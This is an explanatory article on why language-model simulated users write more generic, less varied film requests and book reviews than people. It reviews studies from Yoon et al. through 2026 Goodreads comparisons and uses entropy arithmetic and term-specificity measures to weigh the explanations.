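Writing requests was one of five tasks. In another, Yoon and colleagues told a model to pretend to be someone, such as Mr. Li, who had just seen a certain film, and to give his thoughts in no more characters than a real IMDB review. Software extracted the aspects of the film that each text mentioned, such as the cast or the plot, and whether it described each one positively or negatively. In a second version, the prompt also described the person as not picky, moderately picky or extremely picky.

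| Writer | Aspect entropy | Sentiment entropy | Aspect entropy, with pickiness | Sentiment entropy, with pickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.85 | 1.19 | – | – |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4.86 | 0.29 | 5.20 | 1.09 |
| gpt-4 | 5.57 | 1.11 | 5.59 | 1.34 |
| text-davinci-003 | 5.63 | 0.18 | 5.47 | 0.48 |

Lower aspect entropy means it is easier to guess which aspects a text will mention. Without pickiness in the prompt, text-davinci-003 named 194 different aspects and people named 85, but the model's entropy was lower because it repeated its most common aspects so often. The low sentiment scores come from nearly constant praise. Adding pickiness to the prompt improved gpt-3.5-turbo's results most. It improved gpt-4's results little, since that model's sentiment score was already close to people's and now passed it. It moved text-davinci-003 slightly further from people on aspects.

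A reviewer complained that no human had checked the software's output. Yoon and colleagues replied that they had used the same software on both sets of requests, so its errors would affect both. This only partly answers the complaint, because the software may make more errors on one set than the other. They report that people often give an opinion without naming an aspect of the film, for example by calling it "suitable for background noise". Software that looks for comments on the cast or the plot may miss such remarks, but it should easily detect "the acting is superb".

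The bias towards praise was more extreme when the models could answer only yes or no. Yoon and colleagues asked 100 simulated users whether they had liked each of 200 well-known films. When the prompt described each user only by name, text-davinci-003 answered yes all 20,000 times. For gpt-4, adding the user's pickiness to the prompt raised the correlation between its answers and real viewers' ratings of these films from 0.24 to 0.75.

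Models also mentioned a narrower range of films than people did. In the Reddit data, the films that people mentioned had an entropy of 11.73 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 3,400 films. When gpt-4 was given only a name, its choices had an entropy of 4.78 bits, or about 27 films. When the prompt included one film that a real user had mentioned and the time of the post, the entropy rose to 9.50 bits, or about 720 films. This kind of interaction history raised the entropy for all three models on all three datasets, but it always stayed below that of the people in the same dataset.

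A single title is enough to make a model's choice of films far more varied. The request prompts usually contained titles too, but the wording was still much the same. Knowing which films a person likes seems to help a model guess what else they have seen more than why they like those films.

The final task tested whether models could judge recommendations. When gpt-4 was given a real request, one reply to it and one reply from another thread, it preferred the right reply about 91% of the time. It could evidently use a specific request when someone else had written it. But the models missed some details. A Reddit user wanted films with a loner as the main character, and gpt-3.5-turbo rejected *Nightcrawler* (2014) because it "is not about a loner main character".

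### The 2026 rerun with tuned prompts

Nair, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, repeated most of these tasks in July 2026. They used Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and used software to rewrite the prompts. In each of three rounds, the model answered as 100 simulated users, the researchers used another prompt to score the answers against targets based on text from only ten Amazon customers, and a language model suggested changes to the original prompt.

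In opinions about films, aspect entropy was 6.761 for people, between 4.17 and 5.087 for the GPT models, and 4.720 for Llama with untuned prompts. Tuning the prompts raised Llama's figure to 7.523, so the simulated reviewers were less predictable than real ones. Sentiment entropy after tuning was 1.274, almost the same as the 1.277 for people.

Much of the added variety was in the prompts. In the example that Nair and colleagues print, a model simulates an eight-year-old who has watched a romantic comedy. The original prompt was just a request for her thoughts, while the tuned one calls for at least two detailed examples, a specific scene, remarks on the use of colour and a comparison with her own friendships. A model that follows these instructions will mention more aspects of the film, but few eight-year-olds review films this way.

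The results for requests are stranger:

| Writer | Request-embedding diversity | Word-embedding diversity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.448 | 0.581 | 0.188 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.542 | 0.471 | 0.552 |
| gpt-4 | 0.535 | 0.404 | 0.421 |
| Llama 3.3, original prompt | 0.571 | 0.605 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.3, tuned prompt | 0.609 | 0.779 | 0.235 |

For gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4, every comparison with people is the reverse of what Yoon and colleagues found. The two models now have a higher type-token ratio, lower word-embedding diversity and higher request-embedding diversity than people. Taken at face value, the request-embedding scores would mean that generated requests vary more than human ones.

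The two results probably differ because of the human data. Nair and colleagues took their human figures from Amazon reviews, not from requests that named the same films as the generated ones, and they do not report how much text each type-token ratio covers. The original prompts also told the models to include titles such as *The Secret File of Marco Polo*, and different titles make requests less similar even when the remaining words are identical. Yoon and colleagues used the same titles in the human and generated requests, so their result is more trustworthy.

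Tuning brought the type-token ratio closer to the human figure but moved both embedding scores further from it. Llama's word-embedding diversity was 0.605 with the original prompt, close to the human 0.581, and rose to 0.779. Its request-embedding diversity was already above the human figure and rose further. Text with a high diversity score can still contain stock phrases. The tuned request prompt that Nair and colleagues give as an example is for a "psychologically complex suspenseful thriller" with "strong emotional resonance" and unexpected twists, a description that fits *Joker*, *Memento* and many other films.

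### Simulated users with more to say

If models' requests are general partly because there is no real wish behind them, a model that knows more about the person it plays should make more specific requests. Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *SimInter* with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. They built two profiles of each of 100 ReDial workers. The basic profile contained statistics, such as which genres the worker had mentioned and how often they accepted a recommendation. For the fuller profile, one model interviewed another that was playing the worker, a third removed answers that the worker's real conversations contradicted or did not support, and a fourth added the remaining answers to the profile. Each simulated worker then had four conversations with a film recommender.

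One simulated worker with a basic profile asked for "some intense action" and a good crime or thriller plot. With the fuller profile, the same worker asked for "an action thriller with relentless pacing and some genuinely tight choreography". Average aspect entropy per user rose from 0.859 to 1.619. Across all 100 users, the number of different aspects rose from 174 to 267, and the share of comments that only judged the film as a whole fell from 43% to 7%.

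The fuller profiles also made each user's wording more repetitive. The type-token ratio fell from 0.728 to 0.674, and the action fan used "relentless", a word from the profile, in three of four conversations. This differs from 500 users all writing "gripping". Real people also have favorite words, and a word that one simulated user repeats may help distinguish that user from the others. Shahabi and colleagues did not compare the wording with that of the real workers, so it is unclear whether the repetition is excessive.

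The interviews did not reliably produce specific wishes either. The checking model raised 676 objections in 300 interviews. More than half were about caricature, mostly reasons for a preference that sounded plausible but had no support in the worker's history. Three graduate students rated a sample of the details added to the profiles, and about 40% of their ratings were "generic", meaning that the detail could apply to many users.

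Direct comparisons with people are rare. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, a 2025 study, describes controlled ones as "notably scarce". The largest recent comparison, *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), is about shopping for clothes. In it, 897 paid participants held 4,146 conversations with a shopping assistant. The researchers then had three kinds of simulated customer, all based on Gemini models, talk to the same assistant. One worked from written instructions, one also saw three similar human conversations at each turn, and one had supervised fine-tuning on the human conversations.

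A simple classifier that used only single words and pairs of words could tell human conversations from simulated ones with 92% accuracy, where always guessing "human" would have scored about 54%. A language model trained for the task reached 99%. Word choice therefore still distinguishes simulated customers from real ones, in a domain other than films and with newer models than Yoon and colleagues had. But the classifier's success does not establish that the simulated customers were more general or more alike, because it would do just as well if they were only more polite.

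Fine-tuning on human conversations changed the simulated customers' wording, but it could still be distinguished from human wording. Meshi and colleagues trained a detector only on the instructed customers, and it identified 4% of the fine-tuned customers' conversations as simulated. A detector trained on the fine-tuned customers identified all of them.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) compares GPT-4o, prompted to act as a user, with UserLM-8b, a much smaller model trained specifically for the role. Two conversations that started from the same goal shared less wording when UserLM-8b played the user. The GPT-based users stayed close to the goal they were given and rarely added demands.

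## Why general wording makes many texts alike

According to Yoon and colleagues, the generated film requests are alike because they use general phrases, which fit many films and so can turn up in many requests. People with particular wishes rarely wish for the same thing.

This is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain why more people will write a phrase that fits more films. Simple arithmetic shows the connection and where it can fail.

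### How far a description narrows the choice

If a description has a generality of g, and every film in the catalogue was equally likely beforehand, then the description carries this much information about which film someone has in mind:

information in bits = −log₂ g

Each bit of information halves the number of candidates. In an invented catalogue of 10,000 films, "gripping" fits 2,000, so it has a generality of 0.2 and carries 2.3 bits. "About extreme loneliness" fits 50, so it has a generality of 0.005 and carries 7.6 bits. Singling out one film takes 13.3 bits.

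Suppose a model always picks one of 8 general phrases, each of which fits 2,000 films, while people pick from 500 specific wishes, each of which fits 50. Entropy is highest when all the options are equally common, reaching log₂ 8, or 3 bits, for the model and log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, for people. With equally common options, about 62,000 of the 499,500 pairs in a thousand requests would share a phrase if the model wrote them, and about 1,000 would share a wish if people did.

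The numbers 8 and 500 are invented too, but generality limits what they can be. Eight phrases that fit 2,000 films each give 16,000 matches between phrases and films, or 1.6 phrases per film. Five hundred wishes that fit 50 films each give 25,000 matches, or 2.5 wishes per film. In general, if there are n descriptions and each film fits k of them on average, then n = k / g, and

highest possible entropy = log₂ n = −log₂ g + log₂ k

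The term −log₂ g is the information in a single description. If k stays about the same, writers who use more general descriptions have fewer to choose from. Yoon and colleagues' argument depends on this assumption about k, though they don't state it.

Real choices are never perfectly even. If "gripping" made up 637 of every 1,000 generated requests and the other seven phrases shared the rest equally, the model's entropy would fall from 3 bits to 2. People have favourites too. If half of them chose among the same ten wishes and the other half among the remaining 490, their entropy would fall from 9 bits to 7.1, still far above the model's maximum of 3.

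### Specific words that everyone uses

Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, discussed index terms, the words that a library attaches to documents so that people can find them. "Beverage" suits documents about tea, coffee and cocoa, so an indexer would expect to use it more often than "cocoa". But the number of documents a term applies to also depends on the collection and on indexers' habits. Spärck Jones therefore proposed using that number to measure the term's specificity. A term attached to most of a collection does little to help people find a particular document, even if its meaning is precise.

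Her weighting formula is close to the one for information. In a collection of 200 documents, a term found in 90 gets a weight of 2 and a term found in 3 gets a weight of 7. The corresponding values of −log₂ g are 1.2 and 6.1 bits, so the weight is roughly the number of bits plus one. Search engines still use a later form of this formula, called inverse document frequency. But in a 2004 review of attempts to explain inverse document frequency, Robertson found the explanations based on information theory problematic and preferred ones based on the probability that a document is relevant.

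Spärck Jones's figures also show that general words can give less information together than the sum of what each gives alone. In the same 200 documents, the stems of "boundary", "layer" and "flow" occur in 73, 62 and 144 documents. If the three were unrelated, their information would add up to 3.6 bits and about 16 documents would contain all of them. But documents about boundary layers are usually about flow, so 50 documents contain all three stems, which together give only 2 bits. Adding "complex characters" to "psychological thriller" probably gives similarly little extra information.

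People's requests to these library systems were also fairly general. The average term in the vocabulary occurred in 9 of the 200 documents, while the average term in a request occurred in 31.6. The stem of "flow" appeared in 12 of the 42 requests. Spärck Jones found this unsurprising because people ask for things in the words they know best.

### Variety within and between writers

The second part of the argument concerns who is writing. The total variety in a set of requests splits into two parts:

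H(W) = H(W | writer) + I(W; writer)

W is the wording, which in this example is the phrase or wish that a request contains. H(W | writer) is the entropy of a single writer's requests, averaged over writers. I(W; writer), the mutual information, is how much knowing the writer reduces uncertainty about the wording.

If 500 people each have a different wish and always ask for it, each person is completely predictable. H(W | writer) is then 0, and all of the variation, about 9 bits, comes from differences between people. If one model answers the same prompt many times and makes 8 different requests equally often, there is only one writer, so I(W; writer) is 0 and the total is 3 bits. The model's requests vary more than any one person's, but much less than those of the 500 people together.

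Many comparisons of human and generated text are unbalanced because they compare hundreds of people with repeated runs of a few models. One person asked to write the same request a thousand times would also produce texts that are much alike. The comparison is still fair for simulated users, because they have to stand in for hundreds of different people.

Each person's wish comes from circumstances such as a recent break-up, a child in the room or a film they saw last week. A model has only its prompt, so a developer who wants differences between simulated people has to supply them there. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, divide the variety of generated material in a similar way, with prompts in place of writers:

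H(X) = H(X | T) + I(X; T)

The variety in a model's output X comes partly from differences between the prompts T, measured by I(X; T), and partly from the model itself, measured by H(X | T). In an example from Jalali and colleagues, an image model produced two sets of pictures of a dog with a bird. The first set had similar prompts but showed many breeds. The second showed the same dog and bird in various scenes because the prompts asked for them. Ordinary diversity scores were higher for the second set, while the scores Jalali and colleagues designed to discount the prompts were higher for the first.

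### Why a vague prompt gets a safe phrase

When a model has to make up a reason for wanting films like *Taxi Driver* and *Joker*, many reasons are possible and each is fairly unlikely, but the word "gripping" fits all of them.

Researchers saw this problem in the chatbots of the mid-2010s. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a chatbot on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. When they asked its name and its age, its top-ranked reply to both questions was "I don't know." For the name question, that reply had an average log-probability of −0.91, compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert" (values nearer zero are more probable).

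Only 0.45% of the sentences in the training data contained "I don't know", though Li and colleagues consider this a high rate for such varied material. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) notes that the phrase is a plausible answer to almost any question. Li's thesis, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), adds that dull replies are much alike, while interesting ones differ from one another. The probability of an interesting reply is therefore split among many candidates.

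Suppose 10% of people answer a question about their name with "I don't know", and the other 90% give one of 300 equally common names. Each name has a probability of 0.3%. A system that picks the most probable reply will produce "I don't know" every time, even though 90% of people gave a name.

Li and colleagues' system searched for the most probable reply, whereas current assistants usually draw tokens at random, which weakens the effect. At a temperature of 1, the invented system would answer "I don't know" 10% of the time, as people do. At 0.5, it would do so 79% of the time, if we treat each whole reply as one choice. The older system's problem explains why uncertainty favours general phrases, but not why a model that samples at its default temperature would use them more often than people.

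To discourage general replies, Li and colleagues subtracted a reply's overall popularity from its score:

score = log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

Here S is the message, T is the reply, and λ sets the size of the penalty. "I don't know" loses points because it is probable after any message, while "My name is Robert" keeps most of its score because it is probable mainly after a question about names. The penalty also lowered the scores of ordinary grammatical wording, so they applied it only to the first few words. In another version, they generated a list of candidate replies and raised the scores of those from which a second model could guess the message. On Twitter conversations, this version raised the number of different word pairs per generated word from 0.107 to 0.270. BLEU, which measures overlap with human replies, rose from 4.31 to 5.22.

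### General but varied, particular but repeated

General wording can vary. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (Zhang, Galley and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples "I haven't a clue", "I haven't the foggiest" and "I couldn't tell you", which all mean "I don't know". A chatbot that rotated these replies would score well on word diversity without answering any questions. Li and colleagues had earlier added a second technique for increasing diversity, which produced more wordings without adding new meanings.

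Adding synonyms increases k in the formula for the highest possible entropy. If the model had 64 general phrases instead of 8, the entropy of its requests could reach 6 bits. But each phrase would still fit 2,000 films, so each request would give a recommendation system only 2.3 bits of information.

Specific wording can also be repetitive, as when every request is for a film about a lighthouse keeper. A model can overuse even a word as specific as "goblin". General wording is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make texts alike. Professional writers seem to treat repetitive wording and general wording as separate faults. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) classifies the changes that writers made to generated text, with one category for clichés and another for a lack of specificity and detail.

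Text can be both varied and general, and the largest demonstration of this comes from Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents post. *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) measured the specificity of each comment by comparing its vocabulary with that of the post above it and of ten random posts. A comment that shares no more vocabulary with its own post than with the random ones could have appeared under any post. Most agents varied their wording considerably from comment to comment, with 67.5% above the study's threshold for high variation, but 65% of comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their post.

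In a sample of about 50,000 comments, 56% had no content words in common with their post. Synonyms explain only part of this, since embeddings found a meaningful connection for only 29% of those comments. Shekkizhar and Earle had no human comments for comparison, and people also write general replies such as "so true" under each other's posts. The comments were also short, with a median length of 22 tokens. A model classified many of the comments it judged as spam or self-promotion, and these may be general because an agent's owner wanted to advertise something.

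Measures based on single words are less convincing. One measure in *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) divides the number of specific expressions in a text by its total number of words. It counts only categories such as percentages and the names of people, places and organisations, so "movies about alcoholism" would score zero.

*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results that seem at first to contradict the generality argument. Huang and colleagues had Llama 3 rewrite texts from eight collections without changing the meaning, then used inverse document frequency to measure how rare each word was in the human originals. Among the 2,000 most frequent words, the model's choices were rarer on average. The researchers conclude that models use more specific terms in this part of the vocabulary.

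The examples suggest that a word can be rarer without being more specific. The model replaced "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically". "Significant" may be rarer than "important", but it applies to about as many things. If specificity is measured by rarity, "gripping" would count as specific if it were rare in the reference texts, even if it fitted most of the films in a catalogue. Among the less frequent words, the model's choices were more common than the human ones. It used specialised terms such as "catalyzes" and emotional words such as "humiliated" less often than people did. These words have narrow meanings, so for them the result supports the argument.

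### Missing context or a narrowed model

A model might write general requests because its prompt says too little, or because training has narrowed the range of things it is likely to write. Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Test | If the prompt lacks context | If the model is narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Give people the model's bare prompt | Their requests become general too | Their requests still vary more |
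| Give the model a real person's wish | Its requests vary as much as people's | Stock phrases remain around the wish |
| Give the same context to a base model and its instruction-tuned version | Both vary equally | The tuned version varies less |

Some evidence suggests that a model writes less generically when it has particulars to mention, as it does after reading a whole paper. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test in which researchers took model feedback on scientific papers and reassigned it to other papers. Generic feedback would have agreed with human reviewers' comments equally well after the change. The agreement fell, so the feedback must have been partly specific to each paper. Even so, *Identifying Aspects in Peer Reviews* (2025) found that generated reviews of different papers covered more similar sets of topics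 than human reviews did. The two findings are compatible, because a reviewer can raise clarity and novelty every time and still make a different point about each paper.

The most direct evidence for narrowing comes from Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. They describe human text as a mixture over writers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

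Here c is the conversation so far, u is the next message, and z is the unknown writer, including their mood, beliefs and aims. Drawing a message from this mixture means picking a plausible writer, then a message that writer might send. A base model trained on text from millions of people should approximate the mixture. If it does, running it many times on one prompt is like asking many people. On this view, a model behaves like a single writer only after further training gives it one consistent voice.

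Kang and colleagues tested this on seven open base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Given the same conversations, each model wrote the human participant's next message eight times. On Reddit threads, the base model's messages were more varied in both wording and meaning in all seven pairs. The base models also assigned real human messages about the same probability as their own, while the tuned models assigned human messages a much lower probability than their own. Missing context cannot explain these differences, because both versions received the same conversations.

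In two of the printed examples, a user has just asked an assistant what it is. One real user then asked "What version are you" and the other asked "do you know llama.cpp?", referring to a program for running language models. The tuned version of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, wrote "What can you do?" in both cases, once after a greeting. The base version wrote "What can you teach me?" in one and "How can we make you the me?" in the other, so some of its variety was nonsense.

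Nonsense can raise a diversity score, but it probably does not explain the whole result. Kang and colleagues also compared the overall distribution of the models' messages with that of human messages, using a score that is 1 when the two are indistinguishable. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three collections, and the tuned models scored substantially lower. They also removed exact duplicates before measuring diversity, which would understate the repetition of any model that wrote the same message several times.

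The prompts were not identical, which weakens the comparison. A base model received only the transcript to continue, while a tuned model also received an instruction to simulate the user. Some of the difference in results may come from that instruction.

In a travel-planning task from the same study, each simulated user received a private list of preferences. When the assistant opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?", the human participant replied "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." The tuned model's reply was a request for COVID-friendly places to visit with outdoor seating. Messages from tuned models contained an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences, compared with 0.9 for people, although Kang and colleagues think copying words from the list inflated the models' count.

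A tuned model will state specific wishes if the prompt contains them, and it may state too many too soon. When the prompt contains none, the model writes a narrower range of messages than its base model does. Persona prompts, which describe an invented person, add some of the missing context, but *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that using more of them does not make the messages as varied as people's.

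## Book reviews written by people and by models

A model has more information to draw on when it writes a book review than when it writes a film request. It doesn't have to invent a wish, and for a popular novel, its training data probably included the plot and many readers' opinions. If generated reviews of such a book are still much alike, a lack of context in the prompt can't fully explain the similarity.

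In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) made an early comparison of book reviews written by people and by models. They chose 742 books with 1,000 to 2,500 reviews each on the book-review website Goodreads, and drew ten reviews of 300 to 700 words for each book. They then had five models write ten reviews of every book and discarded incoherent ones. The main prompt contained only the book's title and an instruction to write a "personalized review". All five models date from 2023 or early 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

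### What counts as narrower

Wu and colleagues use the term generative monoculture for output that varies less than the human text a model could have learnt from:

Dispersion(h(x) | x ~ P_gen) < Dispersion(h(x) | x ~ P_src)

Here x is a text, P_src is the distribution of human texts and P_gen is the distribution of generated ones. The function h gives one attribute of a text, such as whether a review is positive, and dispersion is any measure of spread, such as entropy. If seven of ten human reviews of a novel are positive, their sentiment has an entropy of 0.88 bits. If all ten generated reviews are positive, the entropy is 0.

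Whether narrowing is bad depends on the attribute. In the same study, generated solutions to programming problems were correct more than twice as often as human ones, and having fewer wrong answers is desirable.

The result also depends on the comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that findings of this kind change with the baseline, models and questions chosen, and that a suitable baseline for free text is still unclear. Wu and colleagues compare ten readers with ten runs of one model, and many other comparisons of human and generated text have the same imbalance.

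### Different words

The human reviews contained 85,334 different words. The table shows the counts for two of the models, Llama 2 Chat (13 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5. A top-p of 1 means the software cuts no tokens.

| Temperature | Llama 2 Chat, top-p 0.9 | Llama 2 Chat, top-p 1 | GPT-3.5, top-p 0.9 | GPT-3.5, top-p 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18,900 | 19,275 | 15,782 | 15,841 |
| 0.8 | 20,020 | 21,688 | 16,563 | 17,235 |
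| 1.0 | 21,295 | 24,738 | 17,044 | 18,674 |
| 1.2 | 23,509 | 33,908 | 17,368 | 21,059 |

People used 3.4 times as many different words as Llama 2 Chat and 4.6 times as many as GPT-3.5 when the models ran at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1. But these are raw counts, and the human reviews were probably longer. The human reviews contained between 2.2 and 5.2 million words in total, while the generated reviews could contain at most roughly 2.8 million, because each was limited to 500 tokens, or about 375 words.

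In its original form, Heaps' law says that vocabulary grows with the square root of text length, according to *Verifying Heaps' law using Google Books Ngram data* (2016). At that rate, the human reviews would have to be 12 times as long as Llama 2 Chat's for length alone to explain a vocabulary 3.4 times as large. Since no human review had more than 700 words, the generated ones would have to average under 60.

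The square root is an approximation, and *Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law* (2025) finds that the exponent changes with length. With an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the human reviews would still have to be about six times as long to explain the whole gap. If they were twice as long, which is more plausible, their vocabulary would be 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. Length therefore probably explains some of the gap but not most of it.

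Names and misspellings could explain much of the rest. Before counting, Wu and colleagues converted the text to lower case, removed numbers and punctuation, and reduced words to their base forms, so that "novels" counted as "novel". These steps don't remove friends' names, foreign words, typing errors or spellings like "sooooo". The gap between people and Llama 2 Chat at a temperature of 1 is about 60,600 words, or about eight for each of the 7,420 human reviews. A review that mentions two obscure novels and contains a few typing errors might supply most of those eight.

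Models also make spelling mistakes when the temperature is high. Among the generated reviews that the researchers discarded as incoherent, one contains "excrutiatingly" and another spells the novelist Louise Erdrich's surname both correctly and incorrectly. Similar errors in the reviews they kept may account for part of the increase in Llama 2 Chat's count from 24,738 to 33,908.

Word entropy is better evidence because rare words affect it less. In a collection of three million words, 60,000 words that each occur once would raise the entropy by only about a quarter of a bit. The human reviews had an entropy of 9.99, equivalent to an even choice among about 1,000 words if the figure is in bits. Every set of reviews by Llama 2 Chat or by Vicuna, another model in the study, had a lower entropy.

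### Almost nothing but praise

Wu and colleagues used a small program to classify each review as positive (1) or negative (0), then averaged the scores for each book. They report the share of books with an average above 0.95. Because each book has at most ten reviews, an average that high means every review was classified as positive.

| Writer | Training | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
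| Goodreads reviewers | – | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 | Base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna | Llama 2 plus supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Llama 2 plus supervised fine-tuning and preference learning | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | OpenAI's commercial models | 100% |

This way of scoring magnifies small differences. Suppose each of a writer's reviews has the same chance of being positive, whatever the book. All ten reviews of a book would be positive for 2.8% of books if that chance were 70%, 5.9% at 75%, 44.7% at 92% and 82.1% at 98%. Llama 2 Chat may therefore praise books only slightly more often than Vicuna, even though its figure in the table is nearly twice as high. These percentages are rough because readers like some books more than others.

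The base model's similarity to people is strong evidence that further training causes most of the uniform praise. Llama 2 could write a negative review before its developers turned it into an assistant. The base model's reviews did differ from people's in their topics, which Wu and colleagues attribute to Goodreads being only a small part of the training data.

They also conclude that preference learning reduces diversity the most, but the table supports this less well. The figure rises by 39 percentage points from the base model to Vicuna, which had no preference learning, and by another 37 from Vicuna to Llama 2 Chat. Different developers also fine-tuned the two assistants on different examples. A better test would compare Llama 2 Chat before and after preference learning.

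Uniform praise probably also narrows the range of evaluative words. This is an inference, since Wu and colleagues counted all words together. A reviewer who never criticises has no use for "tedious", "preachy" or "overlong", and such critical words may be more varied than words of praise. *Is good more alike than bad?*, a study of how people judge fictitious politicians, cites earlier research which found that positive words were used more often but words for negative events and states were more varied.

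Suppose reviewers choose evenly among 20 adjectives when they praise a book and among 40 others when they criticise one. If 70% of reviews are positive, the adjectives have an entropy of 5.5 bits, equivalent to an even choice among 45. If 98% are positive, the entropy is 4.5 bits, equivalent to an even choice among 22. The entropy falls only because criticism is rarer, since reviewers still choose evenly among the 20 adjectives of praise. A higher share of positive reviews therefore can't explain why a model prefers "gripping" to "absorbing".

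### Fewer stories, more talk of novels

A second program assigned each review to one of about 2,000 topics, which it had learnt from Wikipedia. The generated reviews of a given book covered fewer topics than the human ones. Across all the books, two of the topics that Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna overused have keywords such as "novel", "literary", "bestseller" and "memoir". A topic they underused has the keywords "grace, rob, nick, anna, house, discovers, realizes, killed, confronts, killer".

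Wu and colleagues suggest that preference learning removed words like "rob" and "kill", but "rob" looks like a man's name here, since it appears alongside Grace, Nick and Anna. The keywords resemble a plot summary, so the models may have just retold less of the plot. If so, the shift in topics fits the pattern in the film requests, because a remark about a bestselling novel suits far more reviews than a remark about Anna confronting the killer.

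### Temperature, top-p and celebrities

Raising the temperature or top-p made the reviews more varied, but they remained far less varied than the human ones. The effect of top-p depended on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, raising top-p from 0.9 to 1 added only 375 words to Llama 2 Chat's vocabulary, because unlikely words had almost no chance of being selected. At a temperature of 1.2, the same change added over 10,000 words.

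Above that, the text starts to become incoherent. Wu and colleagues kept a generated review only if its perplexity was 20 or less. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and a value of 20 means that the average token was as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. With top-p at 1, 99.8% of Llama 2 Chat's reviews met this limit at a temperature of 1, but only 51.2% did at 1.5. With top-p at 0.9, 99.4% met it even at 1.5, but the reviews were still far more positive than people's.

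Incoherent reviews can still contain stock phrases. The researchers print extracts from four discarded reviews, and two of the extracts include the word "gripping". One begins by praising a "fast-paced gripping story" and soon becomes ungrammatical.

The filter makes the comparison slightly unfair, since it removed unpredictable reviews only from the generated set. This could matter at a temperature of 1.5, but at 1 the filter removed almost nothing from Llama 2 Chat's reviews, so it can't explain the main result.

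Another attempt started each review at a temperature of 10 and lowered it to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens. The reviews varied less than those generated at a constant 1.2, even though an unusual opening might seem likely to lead to an unusual review.

Celebrity personas helped more. GPT-4 suggested ten people, including the novelist Margaret Atwood, the tennis player Serena Williams and the naturalist David Attenborough, and the models reviewed each book as if they were these people. For Llama 2 Chat, the share of books with only positive reviews fell from 82.1% to 58.1%. The share fell only from 100% to 98.9% for GPT-3.5 and from 100% to 97.6% for GPT-4. Celebrities may be a poor choice because few of them attack other people's books in public.

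A 2025 version of the paper adds more prompts. Roles such as a literature professor or a romance reader produced about as much variety as the celebrities did. Asking for a "critical review" produced the widest range of sentiment, though still narrower than the range in people's reviews. When asked for a negative review, Llama 2 Chat wrote overwhelmingly negative ones, so it could criticise these books but rarely did so without an instruction.

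### Newer models and star ratings

In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (June 2026), Majer, Šnajder and Tutek returned to Goodreads with newer models, though not among the strongest of late 2026. For each of ten books, they compared 300 generated reviews with 300 human reviews from 2017 or earlier. The prompt named the book and its author and asked for a review and a rating from one to five stars. In one version, each of the 300 generated reviews had a different persona.

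Majer and colleagues also tested an assumption behind both studies, that models were trained on reviews like these. They estimate that a web collection used to train OLMo 2, one of the models they studied, contains about 150,000 Goodreads reviews. That is under 1% of the site's reviews of the matching books, but enough to include many opinions.

The sentiment scores below run from −1 to 1 and come from the classifier Wu and colleagues used. The spread is the standard deviation of the star ratings.

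| Writer | Average stars | Spread of stars | Sentiment | Stars with personas | Sentiment with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.52 | 1.30 | 0.03 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.07 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 3.48 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.40 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 3.02 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 4.11 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 3.58 | 0.37 |
| OLMo 2 (1B) | 3.11 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 3.21 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 4.16 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 3.64 | 0.70 |

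The star ratings weaken the earlier finding of uniform praise. Gemini 2.5 gave the books slightly fewer stars than people did, yet the classifier scored its reviews as much more positive. People gave an average of 3.52 stars, which is mildly favourable, but the classifier scored their reviews as neutral. It probably misclassifies some favourable human reviews as negative, perhaps because they include complaints or describe grim plot events. If so, it also exaggerated the gap between people and models in Wu and colleagues' study.

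Models differed from people more consistently in the spread of their ratings, which was smaller for every model. Personas raised it to at most 0.98. With personas, GPT-4.1 mini's average rating was almost exactly the human average, but its spread was 0.70, so it gave far fewer very high and very low ratings. Readers may have disagreed more about these ten books than they usually do, because the books came from a pool chosen to include divisive and poorly rated titles.

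### When further reviews add little

To find out how soon reviews stop adding anything new, Majer and colleagues compared each book's reviews in batches of ten. They matched each sentence in a new batch with the most similar sentence in the earlier batches and averaged the similarities. This average tends to rise as the pool grows, because each sentence has more possible matches. It levelled off after about 100 reviews. New reviews were more similar to earlier ones when GPT-4.1 mini wrote them than when people did, and personas reduced the difference.

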